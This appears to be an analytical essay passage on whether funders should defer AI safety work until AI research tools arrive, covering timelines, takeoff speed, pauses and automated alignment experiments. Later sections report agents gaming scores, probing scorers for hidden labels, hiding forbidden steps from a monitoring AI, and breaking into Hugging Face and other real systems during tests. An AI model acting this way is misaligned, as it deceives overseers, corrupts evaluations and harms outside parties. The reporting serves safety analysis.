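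Forecasts can also change faster than a funder can sensibly follow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automating a company's software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, with Kokotajlo giving a 50% chance that the AI researchers in the table's first row would arrive before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters expected them in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. An officer who had based a five-year plan on the group's median would have had to rewrite it twice in a year.

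### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord, whose 2014 essay compared early work with late work, now argues against planning for any single date. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), he forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

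Ord's main argument is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that equally capable people with other views have judged better, although this happens about half the time. Many of those people are unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. It gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

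Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient and against waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are close, when only crude responses will be possible. If he is right, the officer should not count on the timely warning that made holding money more attractive in the two-period model.

If dangerous AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035, other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans tailored to today's companies and politics.

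Ord thinks specialists undervalue work that takes five years or more to pay off. He used to believe there was no time to write another book, because books take about five years to have much effect. But a one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves 80% of the expected value. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), his median is still 2038. He accepts there that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but says this would hardly matter if the project could otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

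Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, when people will be least prepared. He thinks the specialists already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on an early date, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are working on. He proposes that the field as a whole cover every plausible arrival period while each person specialises in one.

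The dates for the tools and for danger should come from the same forecaster. Combining the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for the tools with Ord's 2038 date for danger would give a window of about eleven years, which neither of them predicts. Ord expects danger later partly because he doubts that AI can yet choose the right experiments or find the important conceptual problems. An AI without those abilities would also be a poor substitute for a safety researcher, so on his view the best tools may come later too.

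### Should early dates get extra weight?

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that forecasts should span a wide range of dates, but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and did not think other experts' views should lengthen these timelines by much.

He also expects work aimed at early dates to do more good. Like Cotton-Barratt, he points out that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. It is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and people tend to think more practically about the near future. He believes early arrival is also more dangerous, which leaves more risk for most kinds of work to remove. Finally, he expects work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at a late date to help less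 if AI comes early.

That last point matters a good deal to the officer. Researchers who spend 2027 testing models for concealed aims will still have their skills in 2035, even if the tests are obsolete. One reader doubted that short-timeline work does so little harm if timelines turn out to be long, because AI companies have used the prospect of early AGI to justify pushing the technology forward. That objection is fair for companies but hardly applies to a grant for testing models. Another reader argued that specialists don't hedge well against early arrival, because they do too much alignment research, which may not finish in time, and too little to delay dangerous AI.

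Greenblatt took more seriously the counterargument that much of the effort should go towards improving futures in which people keep control of AI, and that this work may achieve more if AI arrives late. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought had examined this possibility two months before Ord's essay. They compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asked how much good the same people could do in each, setting aside how likely each date is.

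Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Taylor and MacAskill roughly guess that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a 2027 arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

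They find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once meet that standard, but doubt that funders do. Money is hard to spend well quickly, and over a longer period it can also grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. If dangerous AI arrives later, funders probably also have longer to hire AI researchers that are under human control, and could hire as many as they can pay for. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill favour focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away.

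On this analysis, the officer should give more weight to 2035, and the research lead, who has staff instead of cash, should give more to 2027. The figures are guesses, and both people still have to multiply them by the probability of each date. Someone who thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035 should favour the later date only if its advantage were much larger than 50%.

### Two projects compared

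Suppose the officer can fund either a one-year study of concealed aims in current models or a five-year programme on how models come to have aims. Either is useful only if it finishes before AI becomes dangerous. The short forecast starts from Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and applies the same chance to every later year. The broad forecast uses Ord's figures, with the probability spread evenly between the dates he gives. The chances of finishing in time are as follows.

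| Project finishes after | Short forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 97% |
| 2.6 years | 35% | 91% |
| 3 years | 30% | 90% |
| 5 years | 13% | 80% |
| 6 years | 9% | 76% |

On the short forecast, the programme is the better choice only if its results would be worth at least five times as much as the study's. On the broad forecast, they would need to be worth at least 1.2 times as much, and with Greenblatt's probabilities, about 1.8 times. A slow project with ten times the impact, like those Ord has in mind, would exceed all three thresholds.

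If results count three times as much when danger arrives within five years, because few other people are working on the problem, the required value of the programme's results rises to 13 times that of the study's on the short forecast and 1.6 times on the broad one. Without that extra weight, if the study's findings lose half their value every four years while the programme's lose none, the required multiple falls to about 3.5 on the short forecast. On the broad forecast, the programme is then the better choice even if its results are initially worth only a third as much as the study's.

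The officer could also defer the programme for a year in the hope of better tools. Suppose the tools arrive after that year and can do the whole programme in two years. A team that started now would do a fifth of the work by hand, switch to the tools and finish after 2.6 years, compared with three years for a team that waited. Waiting would reduce the programme's expected value by 15% on the short forecast and by between 1% and 2% on the broad one. If the tools didn't arrive, the programme would finish after six years instead of five, and waiting would reduce its expected value by a third on the short forecast and by about 5% on the broad one.

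Each month of delay therefore causes a larger loss if dangerous AI arrives early, though the delay is shorter if the tools arrive soon. In this example, the tools cut the loss from deferral by more than half under either forecast, but the loss is still far larger under the shorter one. The officer has to weigh that loss against what else the year's money could do, such as paying for the study.

These figures are based on the assumption that the tools and dangerous AI arrive independently of each other, which is probably false. If tools this good always led to dangerous AI within 18 months, the programme would finish too late even if the officer started it today.

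## How does takeoff speed change the answer?

How much research AI tools would produce during the window depends on four quantities:

later output = speed-up × window length × share of AI labour on safety × share of results that hold up

The speed-up is how many times faster than today safety research would go if all the AI labour worked on it. With the window in years, the output comes out in years of safety work at the present pace. If the speed-up is 20, the window is one year and both shares are one half, later output is 5 years' worth. If the window is two months, it is 0.83. (One half is only a placeholder for each share.)

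The formula contains no dates. Suppose a planner decides at the start of 2027 to leave all the work until the tools arrive. If the tools arrive at the start of 2028 and AI becomes dangerous a year later, the planner gives up one year of work by hand and gets 5 years' worth in return. If AI becomes dangerous at the start of 2040 and the tools arrive only two months earlier, the planner gives up nearly 13 years of work and gets 0.83 years' worth in return. The later date makes deferral worse because the planner gives up more years of work by hand.

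A fast takeoff that makes the window six times shorter might also make safety research six times faster. A speed-up of 120 for two months produces as much research as a speed-up of 20 for a year. The faster research makes up for the shorter window only if all of the research can go faster.

### Steps that keep their old pace

Amdahl's law, from computer design, describes how steps that can't go faster limit the speedup of a whole job. If a fraction *f* of the job keeps its old pace and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. When *f* is one fifth and *s* is 20, the whole job runs only about 4 times faster. Raising *s* to 120 increases that to 4.8, and no value of *s* can bring it above 5.

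The table applies this to three kinds of takeoff, with both shares still at one half. Output is in years of present work.

| Takeoff | Speed-up | Window | Output if everything speeds up | Output if a fifth doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 6 years | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 20 | 1 year | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Fast | 120 | 2 months | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Without slow steps, the three takeoffs are almost equally good for deferral. With slow steps, the fast takeoff yields about as much as ten weeks of work at today's pace. The slow takeoff yields the most, but only because it lasts so long, and people working at today's pace would produce more than it does in six years. The foundation officer's own projects do better than the table suggests because all the officer's money goes to safety, which doubles every figure.

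If a fifth of each project keeps its old pace, the one-year study of concealed aims takes 2.9 months with the faster tools, too long for a two-month window. The five-year programme on how models come to have aims takes more than 14 months, too long even for a one-year window. Halving the slow part would make a project 6.9 times faster than it would be without the tools, while doubling the speed of everything else would make it only 4.5 times faster. If the programme's slow year could come first, the officer could pay for it now and leave the other four years' work to the tools, which would do it in 2.4 months.

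Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup for a large batch of separate experiments, because agents can work on one experiment while another's training run finishes. It fits better where every project needs the same few people. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten such a session by only 10%, while eliminating the wait would shorten it by 80%.

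This is why a short window makes handoff tempting. If human checking accounts for the whole slow fifth, a company that drops the checking gets the full speed-up of 20 instead of 4. By the formula, the company would then come out ahead if just over a tenth of the results were sound, compared with half before. But the formula counts only the sound results, and without checking, nobody would know which ones those were.

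### Does capabilities research meet the same limit?

Slow steps in capabilities research lengthen the window, because they delay dangerous AI too. Let the gap be the capability progress that separates useful tools from dangerous AI, measured in years at today's pace. The window is then the gap divided by the speed-up of capabilities research, and the formula becomes:

later output = gap × (safety speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up) × the two shares

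If safety and capabilities research speed up equally, takeoff speed doesn't change how much safety research gets done. For example, if a fifth of the work in both fields can't be sped up and the rest runs 20 times faster, a gap of four years at today's pace shrinks to about 11 months, and safety research produces one year's worth of output in that time. If only safety research has this slow fifth and all capabilities research runs 20 times faster, the gap shrinks to 2.4 months and the output falls to 0.21 years' worth.

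Some slow steps do affect both. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper led by the research institute GovAI. They add that developers may get round this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but they don't know how much either could achieve.

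Relying on human judgement probably slows safety research more than capabilities research. An agent trying to make a model more capable can change something, run a test and see whether the score rises. It is much harder to score whether a model has better aims. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects AI that improves AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, which include safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening.

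In Redwood Research's essay on handoff, however, Ryan Greenblatt expects extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help more with making handoff to AIs safe than with capabilities research. If so, safety research would speed up relative to capabilities research as AI labour became plentiful and chips stayed scarce. That advantage would be largest for conceptual work, where it is also hardest to tell whether an AI's answer is right.

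### How long might the window be?

Ajeya Cotra's estimate of "perhaps a year or less" comes from the summary published with Wiblin's interview. In the interview itself, Cotra was less definite and spoke of "a 12-month window or two-year window or six-year window". With a speed-up of 20 and both shares at one half, those windows would yield 5, 10 and 30 years' worth of work, so the amount is very uncertain even within one forecaster's range.

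Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all of AI research, assuming that the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, or better ones, but each further improvement is harder to find. The balance between these two effects is measured by the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

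The average of those estimates implies that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then AI is progressing ten times as fast as it does now, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Most of that time passes early on, since the first three doublings take ten and a half months and the last three take two. If AI becomes dangerous three doublings after full automation, the window is about ten months. If it becomes dangerous after nine, the window is only seven months longer. So even planners who think AI would have to improve enormously before becoming dangerous can't assume that this will take long. The window would be longer if agents could do most safety research before they had fully automated AI research.

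The evidence for the estimates of *r* is weak. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The data also come from years when companies were buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from hardware. That would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

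The formula reaches infinite speed after about 19 months, which nobody expects to happen. Ord shows that the outcome depends on the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce an improvement that then helps with the next one. Progress can reach infinite speed only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can become extremely fast but never infinite, however much each generation adds. Ord thinks a minimum is likely, in which case growth would speed up as AI replaced human labour, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

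A minimum generation time might still leave very little time for safety work. If each generation took a month and doubled an AI's abilities, those abilities would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord suggests that companies should have to report their generation times, which would also help the officer estimate how long the window is likely to be.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has helped to model this acceleration in two ways. With Daniel Eth, he considered AI that makes the training of each successor a little faster. If this repeated for ever, it would produce unlimited AI labour in a finite time, though Ord points out that Eth and Davidson don't suggest it could go on for ever. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy and adds the effect of higher output paying for more research. In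 its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This result holds even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation of the rest advances fast enough. AI could become dangerous long before growth became infinite, so the six years are not an estimate of the window.

Ege Erdil and others doubt that AI can speed up its own progress very far without many more chips. Researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for both training runs and experiments by the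 same proportion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

Economists have a broader reason to doubt a fast takeoff, which is that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electrification, television and computers spread. Cotra replies that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so technology has accelerated it before. Neither record is much evidence of what would happen over a few months inside an AI company, where research could speed up enormously before it affected national output.

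If the sceptics are right, waiting is less risky, but the tools are also less useful. With a speed-up of 3 and both shares at one half, each year of the window yields 0.75 years' worth of work. The officer would then have little reason to save money for the tools, even with plenty of time to use them.

### Which AI needs the most safety work?

So far we have assumed that the window ends at a single moment, when AI becomes dangerous. Owen Cotton-Barratt instead asks how the need for safety work changes as AI improves. He uses "safety tax" to mean how much people must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability. He expects the tax to be low for AI about as intelligent as people, at least for existential risk. Such an AI would struggle to gain power of its own or to run a leading research lab in secret, and companies would be watching for attempts.

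Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest for AI that is mildly or moderately superintelligent. It should then fall, because by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier AIs will have worked out much of the general theory of making such systems safe. Capabilities research is also most likely to get far ahead of safety research when the tax is highest, because AI may by then have automated the work that is easy to measure and little else. Before this period people set the pace of both kinds of research, and after it AI should be good enough to automate whatever research a company chooses.

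If he is right, the officer can more safely defer work on the hardest stage, because tools at least as good as human researchers should exist before it begins. Safety work for the first human-level AIs still has to come first. But in a fast takeoff, AI could go from human level to the middle period within weeks. The fall in the tax is also uncertain. One reader thought that, without a special effort by developers, even a superintelligence trying to do what they wanted would have only a 30% to 40% chance of reasoning well enough about philosophical questions to avoid an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about the overall picture.

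Greenblatt measures a similar tax in time, as the lead that AIs would need after a handoff to keep their successors safe while staying ahead of outside dangers, such as a less careful company's AI. Greenblatt guesses that with a good start, they would need only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, to have a high chance of success (">90%?").

Greenblatt thinks that AIs about as able as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, so each could do at least two and a half years' thinking in a month. They could also gain time, for example by negotiating with rivals or giving them better safety methods. The required lead could still be much longer, since keeping AI safe might take ten times as much research as making it more capable.

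The guess depends heavily on the "good start". The first AIs must not be scheming against people, and they must be wise and careful enough to make each generation of successors safer than the last, even though people can't check that work. Greenblatt's 90% is the chance of success once people have built such AIs, and doesn't include the chance that people fail to build them. It supports leaving the alignment of later generations to AI, but makes present work on the first generation more important. A company with a three-month lead would also have to decide how much of that time to spend on making the first generation safe and how much to leave for those AIs to work on their successors.

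### Can people make the window longer?

Once useful tools exist, a company or a government can lengthen the window by delaying the next, more dangerous AI. Bostrom makes a case for developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen lives on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

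Waiting can still be better than launching at once if the delay makes AI safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Fast progress continues for about another year before the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Reaching AGI sooner can even be worthwhile, because the period of rapid progress then starts earlier.

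That picture is encouraging for deferral, but Bostrom assumes the rapid late progress rather than deriving it. Gan's model of the takeoff, which assumes no such burst, supports pausing at the start. The answer also depends on the ethical premise, since someone who also counts future generations could accept a very long delay to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. A pause before full deployment may also begin too late, because companies use their newest AIs internally first. Pistillo and colleagues trace this year's first real incidents of AI escaping control to such internal use.

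Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly once it ended, leaving a shorter window than before.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical means and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,324 signatures according to Simon Willison (2026). It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

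One signatory quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Even that could help a good deal. If useful tools would arrive two years before dangerous AI at today's pace, capabilities research running 20 times faster would shrink the gap to about five weeks. Limiting research to three times today's pace would leave eight months.

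The main objection is that competitors won't slow down. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by continuing while the others wait. Axios names this problem in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Responding to an earlier call from Anthropic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never take part. Musk has since backed a call to slow down, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But the objection still has force, because it is much easier for a company to support a slowdown publicly than to stop a training run.

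Governments could change those incentives by imposing the same limits on everyone. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time. Limits on Chinese companies would need an agreement and some way to check compliance. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power to hold back every company except a favoured one.

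Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments could block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow could have that effect, but a wait that applied only to the strongest models would mostly delay the leading companies.

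A stronger objection is that a wait of 60 to 90 days is short. With a speed-up of 20 and both shares at one half, the wait would add 0.8 to 1.2 years' worth of research, or twice that if the company moved all its AI labour to safety during the wait. If a fifth of the work did not speed up, the wait would add only two to three months' worth, or four to six with all the AI labour on safety. The total could be larger if the wait applied to several models in succession.

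A short wait could still decide whether a particular project finishes. The officer's one-year study, which takes 2.9 months with the later tools, can't be done in a two-month window but fits easily if the window is 60 days longer. If the officer expects a two-month window and gives Amodei's proposal a one-in-four chance of taking effect in time, the study's chance of finishing in time rises from zero to 25%. The five-year programme would still be far from finished.

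## Have useful research tools arrived before dangerous AI?

The window opens when AI tools can do much of safety research. By late 2026, AI agents could take some safety projects from the first idea to the final test, but only where a program could score the result. They had shown much less ability at work that requires deciding what to measure.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about automated alignment researchers came with an experiment on a central problem in alignment, how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a model about eight times its size for the more capable AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train the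 strong model without seeing the correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task in which a model judges which chat reply people preferred. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing and model use. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later experiment, two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost $16,800, so the agents achieved a much higher score for a similar amount of money.

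The agents did better with a little human direction. When each agent started from a different, loosely described line of research, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents left to choose for themselves soon settled on the same few approaches. In preliminary runs, more detailed guidance hurt. Agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with no set procedure, and even worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

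Some of the methods did not transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and not on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they set it up badly, and they did not try several variations. Still, the agents had found methods that exploited features of particular small models and datasets, and safety research eventually has to work on the largest models.

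The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also recovered some hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of this. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they could also keep whichever random variant happened to score best. The successful transfer to new datasets is therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97.

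### Fixing known failures

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten familiar problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit the result for scoring.

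The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The 28 experienced researchers in the human comparison each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the people could not test or revise their ideas. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and labour that cheap makes it possible to try 150 methods.

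Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas also made no difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which assigned directions helped. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier directions were loose and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. In the August experiment, the agents that explored more widely did no better.

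The agents still relied on human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one approach, which built on a technique published in 2023. When the researchers removed the initial literature review in a single test run, the score fell from 29% to 21%. People had also chosen and checked the benchmarks. If the field had deferred all of that work, the agents would have had less research to build on and no benchmark scores to improve.

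The result most relevant to deferral comes from a smaller test in the same work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker AI thus did much of the alignment of a stronger one, but the audit covered only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

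Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. Ten made training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their plans. No cheating attempt became a reported method, though according to the paper, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

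In both experiments, people decided what would count as success before the agents began. These preset tests let the agents learn from hundreds of attempts without people having to judge each idea. Most of the remaining problems in alignment don't come with such tests, and errors can go unnoticed in work that is hard to check. Research may also be slower, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while the August experiment could score a new method every half hour. Its authors worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

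### Choosing the next experiment

A good researcher also knows which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. The test, released in October, has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt can use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

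The human baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. A model that matches the baseline score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, while an expert cost $9,123.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout both periods. If both trends continue for a year, the foundation officer who waits will get about 16 times the chip-time efficiency but final results less than twice as good.

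The tasks in TasteVal are also unusually easy to score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts knew how their work would be scored. Still, the size of the drop is a reason not to assume that the 2.3 figure applies to alignment research, which often lacks a clear score.

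None of the 540 final submissions examined contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. People were better than the models at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The test didn't require anyone to decide which problem was worth solving.

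The ability it does measure is as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safe. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. For the officer, though, evidence of better research tools also brings the expected date of danger closer.

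There is less evidence on how well AI judges research that lacks a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test based on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic has also built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety experiment proposals written by Claude, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with those preferences only about 77% of the time, even though the test's designers looked for cases in which people agree. A high score would show that a model shares the researchers' preferences, but not that the preferred experiments would be more informative.

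### How much of a company's research does AI lead?

Experiments with a fixed task can't show how much AI contributes to everyday research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

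The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at that level or above. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area the company measured.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the ratings are rough. But the figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research and doesn't separate alignment from capabilities. A company could report the same figure if its agents led much of its work on training efficiency but none on alignment. TasteVal has a similar limitation, since it includes some alignment work but gives one multiplier for all eight tasks.

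METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate has the opposite limitation, because it concerns progress in capabilities. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

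Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much AI speeds up alignment research. So there is reasonable evidence that AI is already speeding up the work that brings dangerous AI closer, but no measurement of whether safety research is keeping up.

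### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

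Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

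Pistillo and colleagues report that all the leading companies had incidents of some kind this year. They describe the incidents as "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could do great damage but that people can still contain, though doing so may be very difficult or expensive. None of the incidents amounts to the irreversible catastrophe that defines dangerous capabilities here.

The incidents show that agents can get into real systems and work together in large numbers, and that companies can't be relied on to contain them even during tests. They don't show that an AI could keep running after people discovered it, gather enough resources to resist a shutdown, or help someone make a weapon capable of killing millions. In the Anthropic cases, the agents were also doing a version of what the testers had told them to do. Attacking a real company by mistake is alarming, but it isn't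 an attempt to gain power.

The incidents also don't set an upper limit on what these models can do. Agents trying to get a better test score had no reason to try to take over anything, so the incidents don't show whether they could. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a May report in which METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is an AI running outside its developer's control. A small one may be easy to shut down, but it would be a step towards an escape that might not be.

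The break-in at Hugging Face also resembles the cheating in the alignment experiments. Agents in the experiments probed a scoring program to recover hidden labels, and those in the break-in attacked a company to learn how a test worked. The persistence that makes agents productive researchers can make them dangerous when they break rules to raise their score. This supports the worry that useful research tools and dangerous AI will arrive together, although the same models have so far done useful safety research without causing a catastrophe.

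### Will capabilities research speed up first?
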